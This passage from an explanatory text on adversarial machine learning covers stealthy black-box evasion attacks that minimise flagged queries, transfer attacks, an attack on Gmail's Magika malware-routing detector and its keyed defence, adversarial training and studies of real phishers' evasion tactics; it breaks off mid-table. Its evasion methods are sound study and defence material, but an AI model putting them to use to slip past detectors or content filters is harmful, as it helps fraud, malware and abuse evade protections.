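Query counts treat all queries as equal. That is reasonable if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one, but a system that looks for fraud or banned content reacts differently to what it catches. An ordinary holiday photograph costs the person who uploads it almost nothing, while a banned one can get the account closed. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore separate the two costs:

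cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

A query is flagged when the model places it in the class the attacker is trying to escape. In ImageNet tests that treated the picture's original class as the forbidden one, at least half of every existing attack's queries were flagged. RayS, the most efficient attack, had 244 of its 328 queries flagged.

The card thief loses a card after two or three refusals, so 244 refusals would use up 80 to 120 cards and cost him roughly 1,600 to 2,400 euros. Many of his other queries would be real purchases. Identity checks often limit failed attempts too, so an attacker may run out of tries long before he finds the boundary.

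An attacker can trigger fewer flags by changing how he searches. Suppose he divides the distance between a harmless picture and a forbidden one into 10,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, but about half of them are flagged. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end may take up to 10,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. He can also move 100 steps at a time until the first flag, then go back 100 steps and continue one step at a time. This takes at most about 200 queries and triggers at most two flags. The problem is the same as the egg-drop puzzle, which asks for the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking when there are only one or two eggs to break.

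Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt existing attacks on this principle and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total, which is worthwhile if avoiding flags matters more to the attacker than limiting total queries. Attacks that limit the overall (L2) size of the change needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries, and the researchers consider them probably impractical.

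They also tested 200 pictures on the commercial detector of sexual images. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The stealthier version needed more queries, 311, but only 79 were flagged, less than half as many. Flagged queries carried no penalty on this detector, so the researchers estimated their effect elsewhere using Meta's published policy, which restricts an account for one day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the original attack would need 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12. Both attacks would be harder against an operator that can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

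The stealthier attacks may still be too conspicuous. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender, who can then slow the account down, block it or ask a person to look. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) proposes a more cautious halving search and a way of estimating gradients that draws more of its samples from the side of the boundary where queries are less likely to alert the defender. Both can be added to existing attacks.

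### The attacker prepares on a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model instead of querying the real system, so the real system flags nothing during the preparation.

An adversarial example made on the substitute is more likely to fool the real model the more closely the two models' gradients agree. In the earlier fraud example, 100 moves in the right direction, worth 0.005 each, lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.2. Suppose the thief uses a substitute that gives the right direction for 80 features and the wrong one for 20. The score falls by (80 − 20) × 0.005 = 0.30, to 0.40, and the payment still goes through. With 65 right and 35 wrong, the score falls only to 0.55 and the bank blocks the payment. The thief needs at least 70 right directions, and he can't tell from the substitute alone whether he has them.

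An attacker could improve a substitute model by training it on the real system's answers. But he would need examples that the system flags as well as ones that it accepts, so he would face the same disadvantages as an attacker who queries the system directly.

Many experiments make transfer look easier than it is because the attacker and the victim train on the same data. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer when they train on different data. The study varied the source of the dataset, the model's architecture (the design of its layers) and the balance between classes, which together give DUMB its name.

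They set three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of 10,000 pictures through Bing and another through Google. They trained three kinds of network, AlexNet, ResNet and VGG, on each set at four levels of balance, from equal classes to a ratio of 20 to 80. This produced 72 models, 24 for each task. They then used each model as a substitute to attack every model for the same task, with seven attacks that optimise the change to the picture. They also tried six simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. In total they ran nearly 13,000 tests.

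A difference in architecture reduced the attacks' success the most. The optimised attacks worked best when substitute and victim had the same architecture, even if their data or class balance differed, and many were almost useless when the architectures differed. The best attack was TI-FGSM, a version of the fast gradient sign method designed to transfer between models. On the men and women task, it succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions.

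How well attacks transferred also depended on the task. They transferred far better between models that told men from women than between models that told bicycles from motorbikes, which made far fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures and were nearly always right. Three tasks are too few to show that accuracy causes resistance, but models also make many mistakes when detecting fraud and hate speech, so attacks may transfer well there too.

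When the victim model had trained on four times as many pictures of one class as of the other, attackers could easily pass off pictures of the rare class as the common one, whatever the class balance of the substitute model's training data. Disguising the common class as the rare one was extremely hard. This asymmetry helps attackers in security applications, where malicious examples are usually the rare class and the attacker wants them to pass as ordinary.

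The evidence on data sources is weaker. For men and women, attacks on the models trained on Google pictures worked better than attacks in the other direction, but those models were also less accurate. For cats and dogs, the paper reports a statistically significant difference between the two directions but describes their results as almost overlapping.

### The attacker gets no feedback

An attacker who can't see how a system responds can still use a transfer attack or a simple edit, but can't tell which attempts worked, and so can't improve on a near miss or stop after succeeding.

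An attacker can make simple edits to an image without a substitute model or feedback from the victim model. Alecci and colleagues ran 336 comparisons per task, testing each of six edits against each of seven optimised attacks under eight combinations of conditions. The edits did better in 79 comparisons for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. In most of these cases, the substitute and victim had different architectures, which is the most likely situation for an outsider. The most effective edit was a black square, which also altered the picture most. A person would notice it at once, so it suits only an attacker who doesn't have to fool people.

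An attacker without feedback can compensate by making many attempts. If each of ten altered spam messages independently has a 30% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In practice the attempts are rarely independent, because a single rule may block all ten, and the attacker would not know to try something else.

### A transfer attack on a production malware detector

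*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, tested several of these levels of access on the system Gmail uses to scan attachments for malware. Scanning every file with every detector would be too slow, so the system first looks for signatures of known malware. A neural network called Magika, working alongside older tools, then identifies the file's type, and the system sends the file to a scanner for that type. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another type of file can have it sent to a scanner that doesn't specialise in PDFs, which is easier than fooling the PDF scanner.

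Google had published Magika with its parameters, and Gmail was using the same version, so any outsider had white-box access to this part of the system. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack used gradients to find the most influential bytes, tried replacement values and kept those that raised the loss most. On 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types, changing five bytes per file made Magika misidentify 90%.

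Many of those changes would have broken the files, so the researchers next allowed changes only to bytes that a file can lose without harm, such as comments. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. The attack fooled Magika 90% of the time when it could change at most 13 bytes, and always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

These rates measure how often Magika misidentified files, not how often malware reached an inbox. The paper reports one demonstration against the whole system. With Gmail's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They had also removed its extension, because Gmail uses extensions as well as Magika to choose a scanner. A missing extension can stop the recipient's computer from opening the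 file, although Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, still opened this one correctly.

They then looked for a defence that would let Google keep a public version of Magika while Gmail used a private one. Retraining the same network from a different random start reduced the success rate of a transfer attack with ten changed bytes to 35%, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the parameters. But an attacker who trained enough substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as one who had the private model. Making the private model read different parts of the file also helped at first, but attackers with many substitutes again succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training helped against small changes, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and to below 90% in its strongest form.

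The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more. The private model learns from scrambled files, so it stays accurate, while an attacker without the key has to train substitutes with the wrong scrambling. Even with 512 substitutes and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed it in Gmail.

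The defence depends on the key staying secret. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access or a very large number of queries could still succeed. Changing many bytes at random also fools the new model some of the time. The researchers aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the easiest part of the system to attack.

### How black-box access becomes white-box

Publishing a model's parameters, often called releasing open weights, gives everyone white-box access to the model and partial access to the systems that others build on it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), almost half of the 271 practitioners surveyed said they fine-tune a third-party model, meaning they train it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a substitute that shares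 the target's architecture and much of its training, which is close to the best case in the DUMB experiments.

A company that puts a model on customers' devices takes a similar risk. An app that scores pictures on a phone without contacting a server must include the model's parameters, and the phone's owner can try to extract them. Special hardware can keep the parameters hidden, but the owner can still submit inputs and observe the model's decisions. If the device does not report these queries, the operator can't count flagged ones or close an account. The phone's model may also be a smaller version of one on the company's servers, so attacks prepared on the phone may transfer to the larger model.

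An attacker can also steal the parameters, for example by breaking into a server or paying an employee. Copying the model file leaves the original intact, so the operator may not notice. Retraining the model limits the damage, but the Magika experiments suggest that the stolen version would remain a good substitute. Querying the model usually produces only an approximate copy, although the copy can be exact if the model is a simple weighted sum.

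### How much access outsiders have

Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what third parties could access in the systems they worked on. Between April and July 2023, they used social media, professional groups and personal contacts to recruit people who work directly with AI models.

| Part of the system | Third parties have access | Third parties have no access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
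| Inputs to the deployed model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, partly because some people skipped questions. The most common combination, at 32.8%, was access to inputs and outputs but not to the training data or the model. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the outputs. Only 4.1% gave them enough access for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% gave them enough for a black-box one.

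Research often assumes more query access than many deployed systems allow. Respondents tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. 36.5% allowed none, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet 8 of the 11 black-box evasion attacks in the comparison needed a number in that range. Based on these answers, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the respondents' systems, and one that needs 100 against about 29%. Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 therefore adds few targets, but cutting it to a handful could add many more.

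The gap is similar for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker controls 10% to 30% of the training data. Since few companies give outsiders access to their training data, Grosse and colleagues looked at how much of the data came from public sources, which an attacker might be able to alter. 30.3% of respondents used no public data, and another 20.4% used it for less than a tenth of their training data. For at most 10.7% of respondents, the public share was in the range the papers assumed.

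The survey is only a rough guide to fraud detection in particular, because just 4.8% of the respondents, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance. The questionnaire also grouped clients with a company's own employees rather than with third parties, so the figures may understate what a bank's customers can access.

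## Adversarial training, the attack used as a defence

In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack on the model and then trains the model to respond correctly to the altered inputs, which makes it harder to fool. This reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, requires a lot of computing, and protects only against attacks similar to those used in training.

### The min-max formula

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on altered pictures as early as 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

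min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols x, y, θ and J mean the same as in the fast gradient sign method. δ is a change to the input, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. For images, S usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each input, and the outer minimisation finds the parameters that minimise the average of these worst losses. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unchanged inputs.

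The worst change to the bank's fraud scorer, calculated earlier, lowers a payment's score from 0.7 to 0.2. This drop of 0.5 is the limit on the change to each feature, 0.05, times the total size of the weights, 10. Training on the altered payment pulls every weight towards zero, because the attack exploits large weights. Suppose training reduces this total to 4 and the unaltered payment now scores 0.75. An attack with the same limit lowers the score by only 0.2, to 0.55, and the bank still blocks the payment. But a model with smaller weights also responds less to faint signs of fraud, which helps to explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking.

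### One training step

A neural network has no such shortcut, so the training program has to search for the worst change. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel move by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. One training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a small batch of labelled pictures.
2. It shifts each pixel by a random amount of up to 8.
3. It runs the multi-step gradient attack described earlier, taking seven steps of 2 per pixel and keeping every pixel within 8 of its original value.
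4. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered pictures and their original labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

The program then runs a new attack on the next batch. It can't reuse old altered pictures indefinitely, because the model's parameters have changed and a different alteration may now cause a larger error.

The last step treats the altered picture as fixed, although the worst alteration depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst input gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Neural networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds only an approximate worst case. In the experiments, however, the loss on altered pictures fell steadily during training.

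The search might also miss an alteration much worse than the one it finds. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures, and the final losses were always close together. They conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

Training on alterations made in a single large step is less reliable than training on those found by a longer search. The network can learn to handle the few alterations that one step produces and remain defenceless against a longer search. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a limit of 16/255 correctly classified 74.61% of ordinary pictures but none of those altered by a stronger attack.

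The size of the network also affects whether adversarial training works. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the full attack, some gave every picture the same label. Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% correctly.

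### How adversarial training differs from an attack

| | Evasion attack | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Someone who gains from an error | The model's developer |
| When | After deployment | Before deployment, and again when retraining |
| Access | Anything from the parameters to no feedback | The parameters, training data and labels |
| What changes | The input | The training inputs, and through them the parameters |
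| Limit on the change | Whatever the attacker's situation imposes | The set S that the developer chose |
| Purpose | A wrong output | Correct outputs on altered inputs |

An attacker who has a model's parameters can use them to compute an altered picture and submit it to the model. In adversarial training, the developer alters a picture by the same computation, but uses it to update the model's parameters and then discards it.

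Adversarial training also resembles poisoning, because both change the data a model learns from. But a poisoner wants the model to make mistakes, while the developer keeps the correct labels so that the model learns to avoid them.

The word "adversarial" has other meanings in machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, one network is trained to produce artificial data and a second is trained against it to distinguish that data from real data. The aim is to produce realistic data, and nobody is attacking a deployed system. Red-team testing means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. It changes the model only if the developer uses the findings, for instance as training data. Some scientists, including physicists, also train models on deliberately distorted inputs to prepare them for measurement errors, but a faulty instrument, unlike an attacker, has no goal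 and does not adapt.

### What robust models achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares models by their robust accuracy, the share of inputs they still classify correctly under a stated attack. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines three attacks that use gradients and one that uses only the model's scores. The table's ImageNet results come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 models from the leaderboard, and its other results come from RobustBench. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

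| Test set and limit per pixel | Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leading model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leading model | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leading model | 78.80% | 62.12% |

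Adversarial training brings a large gain on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who has the leading model's parameters can still make it fail on 26% of the pictures. An attacker who can choose the starting picture would need to try about four on average, all on his own computer. The model would give more protection against an attacker who has to disguise one particular picture.

These figures have not changed for some time. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard is incomplete, though. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

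### What they cost

The table understates the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which it puts at about one percentage point, because the leading robust model is much larger than the ordinary one beside it and was trained on 300 million additional artificial images. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, where published results existed. The robust models were less accurate by 7.9 points on average on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models, and the averages include older methods that later ones have surpassed.

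An operator choosing a model can also consider ordinary models of other designs. The best one on CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, making 5 errors per 1,000 ordinary pictures, while the leading robust model makes 63. Bunzel complains that papers on robust models seldom report this gap, so a reader cannot tell from the stated accuracy whether a robust model has lost two points or ten. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many inputs come from attackers and how much harm each kind of error does.

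The other main drawback is the computation required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Training the leading CIFAR-10 model took them more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, they estimate that accuracy under attack rises slowly with computation and levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

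People do not score 100% on these pictures either. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their model, and estimated that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. One was a horse that people no longer recognised as a horse. The limit of 8/255 per pixel therefore allows some changes that alter what the picture shows, and no model should be expected to keep the original label for those pictures.

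*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a one-step training method that needs less computation than ten-step training and is nearly as robust, with 22.93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 compared with 23.78%. Both figures are for a small network and are far below the leading model's 42.66%.

### Beyond images

The same formula is harder to apply to language models. Their ordinary training is already expensive, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite several researchers who doubt that making such models robust is practical. It is also unclear what S should contain. An attacker can completely reword a request without changing its meaning, so a limit on the number of changed words does not describe the possible attacks. Training a model to refuse known jailbreaks does not establish how it will respond to new ones.

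For tabular data, a simpler model may be a better choice than adversarial training. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect intrusions in computer networks, with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 features. Attacks succeeded more often against deeper models and, generally, against models with more features. A shallow model with few features resisted attack better than deeper, adversarially trained models that used all the features, and it took less time to train.

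The effect of the number of features agrees with the formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the harmful shift grows with n. However, the study is a draft and used only three standard gradient attacks. An attack designed for the shallow network might do better. Removing features also discards information. With only 12 features, the networks missed about 4% to 5% of intrusions, compared with almost none with 30 or more.

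### Attacks outside the trained limit

The conclusion that a model is secure because it has had adversarial training depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that attackers will keep to the changes in S, that the developer has tested the model with an attack adapted to its defence, and that the model is the weakest part of the system.

Attackers have no reason to respect the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that limit. The line that Gilmer and colleagues drew across a digit also falls outside such a limit. MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, including colour changes and slight warping of the picture.

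Adversarial training can protect somewhat against changes beyond those used in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that the billion-parameter ImageNet model, which was trained against changes with an L∞ limit, also beat the previous best such models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 points under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. These attacks still limit pixel changes, so the result gives little reason to expect protection against an attacker who replaces the whole picture.

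The developer can choose a more realistic S. For the card thief, S would contain large changes to the ten features he controls and none to the rest. Training on such changes would teach the bank's model to rely less on those features and more on facts the thief can't change, such as the age of the account. But it is hard to predict what attackers will do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that no known defence guaranteed protection against the attacks those systems were most likely to face. A developer can retrain on each new kind of attack, but attackers then look for another.

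### Attacks adapted to the defence

Even within the limit, a model's measured resistance depends on the attack used to test it. One method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* achieved 51.31% robust accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. A fixed set of attacks may also miss a weakness specific to one defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, limited only by the threat model.

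Many defences disrupt the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. For example, k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input makes the scores jump, so the gradient no longer gives the attacker a useful direction. AutoAttack measured the robust accuracy of one such model at 18.50%. Repeated runs of an attack that does not use gradients helped reduce it to 7.40%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that reduced an adversarially trained model with this defence to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves on its own.

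*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke every defence, usually with simpler attacks than those in the papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often left a model less robust than adversarial training alone. A model does not learn to correct weaknesses that the attack used in training can't find.

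Small claimed improvements can disappear in the same way. MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained model. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 model appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the new operation lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. The leading ImageNet model in the table also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, so it may be a little too high.

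Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies that claim with a tool that searches combinations of known techniques. The tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or better on the rest. Such a tool can expose a weak defence with little effort, but a specialist may still break a defence that the tool cannot.

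Adversarial training has withstood years of stronger attacks better than most alternatives. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for their method. The robust accuracy of several other defences on the same leaderboard has fallen to almost zero.

### The case for worst-case testing

These tests assume an attacker who has the parameters and knows the defence. Few real attackers do, so the tests can greatly overstate the danger from a particular outsider. The CIFAR-10 network that was right 45.8% of the time under a white-box attack was right 64.2% of the time when the attack was built using a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was built using a copy with ordinary training.

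Worst-case tests are still useful, because a model that resists an attacker with the parameters will also resist one who knows less and can make only the same changes. The result remains valid even if the parameters leak. elShehaby and Matrawy tested white-box attacks for this reason, although they consider such access highly unrealistic for intrusion detectors. Testing against weak attackers can also give a false impression of progress. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observe that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences.

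However, the test is a worst case only in terms of what the attacker knows. It may limit the attacker to small pixel changes that a real attacker would never choose to make. An operator needs a test that gives the attacker ample knowledge and allows the changes a real attacker could make.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, so the developer does not have to rely on any particular attack. In the bank's weighted sum, if no feature can move by more than 0.01, the score of 0.7 can fall by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, to 0.6. The bank will then block the payment whatever combination of changes the thief chooses. With a limit of 0.05, the score could fall to 0.2, so robustness cannot be certified.

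Calculating exactly how much an attack could change the scores is usually impractical for a large neural network, so certification methods calculate a limit that the change cannot exceed. If that limit is too loose, an input may get no certificate even though no attack on it would work. Certification therefore gives a minimum for the true robust accuracy. Testing with attacks gives a maximum, because a stronger attack might succeed on more inputs.

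RobustBench includes one model with such a proof, published in 2020. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and it scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true accuracy under attack lies between the two. But the model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly, less than half the rate of the leading model. Later work has certified newer designs. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certified vision transformer, a type of image network, but its results trail those of the best certified models.

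Certificates remain valid against any stronger attacks developed later, provided the attacker stays within the stated limit, but they cover only the model.

### The rest of the system

Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed systems and found that weaknesses often lay in the code that combined several models' outputs. For example, one model might fail to reject an invalid input and pass it to a second model that was not designed to handle it. Making each model more accurate does not fix such errors, nor does proving how one model responds to small changes in its input.

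Two measures elsewhere in the system can also provide protection without retraining the model. Even with full knowledge of the software and parameters, researchers who attacked these systems seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a system stop accepting inputs from someone who has submitted several bad ones. They also found that objects designed to fool a camera worked in some frames of a video and not in others, so an operator could treat rapidly changing predictions as a sign of attack.

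Adversarial training can still be worthwhile in a system with other weaknesses, because it may force an attacker to spend more time or use a method that is easier to notice. It helps most where the model is the easiest part to attack, but even there another defence may be better. For example, scrambling with a secret key was a better defence for Gmail's file-type detector.

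## What attackers of deployed systems have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that people who attack deployed systems mostly rely on guesswork and knowledge of their trade. They rarely work like the attacker assumed in the worst-case tests described above, who has the model's parameters and uses gradients to find the most harmful change. The claim concerns the attacks that companies have seen so far, and the researchers concede that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future.

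Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" returned only two and "adversarial machine learning" only six. Two years earlier, the consultancy Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The database is a weak test of that prediction because it contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so the researchers turned to organisations that see attacks directly.

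### Facebook's four layers

A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence:

- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It also stops anyone from submitting many test pictures in a short time, which most black-box attacks require.
- The access layer checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts.
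- The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting unusually fast.
- The application layer examines the content itself, with image and text classifiers of the kind that researchers usually attack.

The layers share information. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook can lower the rate at which it may post. Once a layer classifies a post as malicious, separate software decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, require the user to pass a test that bots fail, or wait. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, and they may get different responses to the same post. Inconsistent responses would produce wrong results in the halving search described earlier, which relies on the same input always getting the same answer.

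Suppose each of four layers independently misses 30% of spam. Then 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the spammer's posts get through. A perfect adversarial example against the content classifier would raise this to 0.3³, or 2.7%. Defeating the access layer would gain him just as much, and he could do that without any knowledge of machine learning, for example by buying genuine accounts.

Those rates are invented. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, do not publish how much spam each layer stops. They explain why an attack on the classifier alone would achieve little, but they give no count of what spammers tried.

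### A month of phishing pages

The second study does count attacks. A security company runs a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to collect visitors' passwords. The detector examines pictures of web pages with several image classifiers, which, for example, compare logos or look for login forms. It gives each page a score, blocks or allows the page automatically when the score is clear, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. A phisher can learn the result only by subscribing to the product, visiting his own page through it and waiting to see whether the page appears on a blocklist.

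In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues took the 9,174 pages it had marked as uncertain for the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often. Two of the researchers independently looked for pages that could be adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after checking about 4,600 pages. The other pages they checked were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

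| What the phisher had done | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added extra forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Changed the background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
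| Masked part of the image | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some phishers combined several tactics. Many of the tactics make it hard for software to read the text in a picture, and phishers have used them for decades. One page asked for a "Passwrd". A phisher can make any of these changes in an image editor or a text editor.

These pages are still adversarial examples in the broad sense used here. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest, which is that attackers do attack models, but probably with low-effort changes they think of themselves. Training the detector only against tiny pixel changes would not defend against most of these tactics.

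The sample includes only pages about which the detector was uncertain, which is a serious limitation. A phisher who fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" score, and no analyst would have looked at his page. Gradient attacks are good at producing such scores, because the attacker can keep changing the page after its score crosses the threshold. The study is therefore weak evidence about the most skilled phishers, though it is good evidence of what ordinary ones do. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of all 100 pages, so others can check their classifications.

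### The contest that the slowest team won

The third study, also about phishing, was a contest that security companies organised in 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code of each so that the page looked the same to a visitor but evaded seven detectors. Each detector gave every submitted page a probability of phishing between 0 and 1, and a result below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Contestants could query the detectors as often as they liked over 42 days, but if teams tied on evasions, the one with the fewest queries won.

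Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used 47% fewer queries than the third team and 97% fewer than the fourth, and query count is the measure that most research papers use to compare attacks.

Ranking the contestants by working time gives a different order. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who made their last submission on the final day. They had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. They relied instead on expert knowledge of web pages and on watching the other contestants. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team submitted its queries automatically, probably with little human effort.

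If every calendar day is counted, the winners spent 2 × 42 = 84 person-days and the third-placed entrant spent 12. At 200 euros per person-day, the winners' labour cost 16,800 euros and the other entrant's cost 2,400. The winners used 288 fewer queries but spent 14,400 euros more on labour, so their method would be cheaper only if each query cost more than 50 euros. Counting every calendar day overstates the winners' effort, because they spent some of those days waiting, but even with half as many days, the third-placed attack would be much cheaper at ordinary query prices.

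How much an attacker gains by making fewer queries depends on the target. A card thief who loses a 20-euro card after two or three refusals pays about 7 to 10 euros per refusal, so he has some reason to work slowly. Someone testing pages on an antivirus program at home pays almost nothing and can automate the work. The contest was also easier than most real attacks in one respect, because contestants could see the detectors' scores.

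### Eight supposedly real cases

If gradient attacks were common outside the laboratory, some should appear in collections of real cases. Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight well-known examples in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They counted a case as real if it happened outside academia, the affected organisation did not want it, and the attacker meant harm. They then looked for reasons a criminal might not bother with the attack, such as an easier way to reach the same goal.

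| Case | What happened | Assessment by Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
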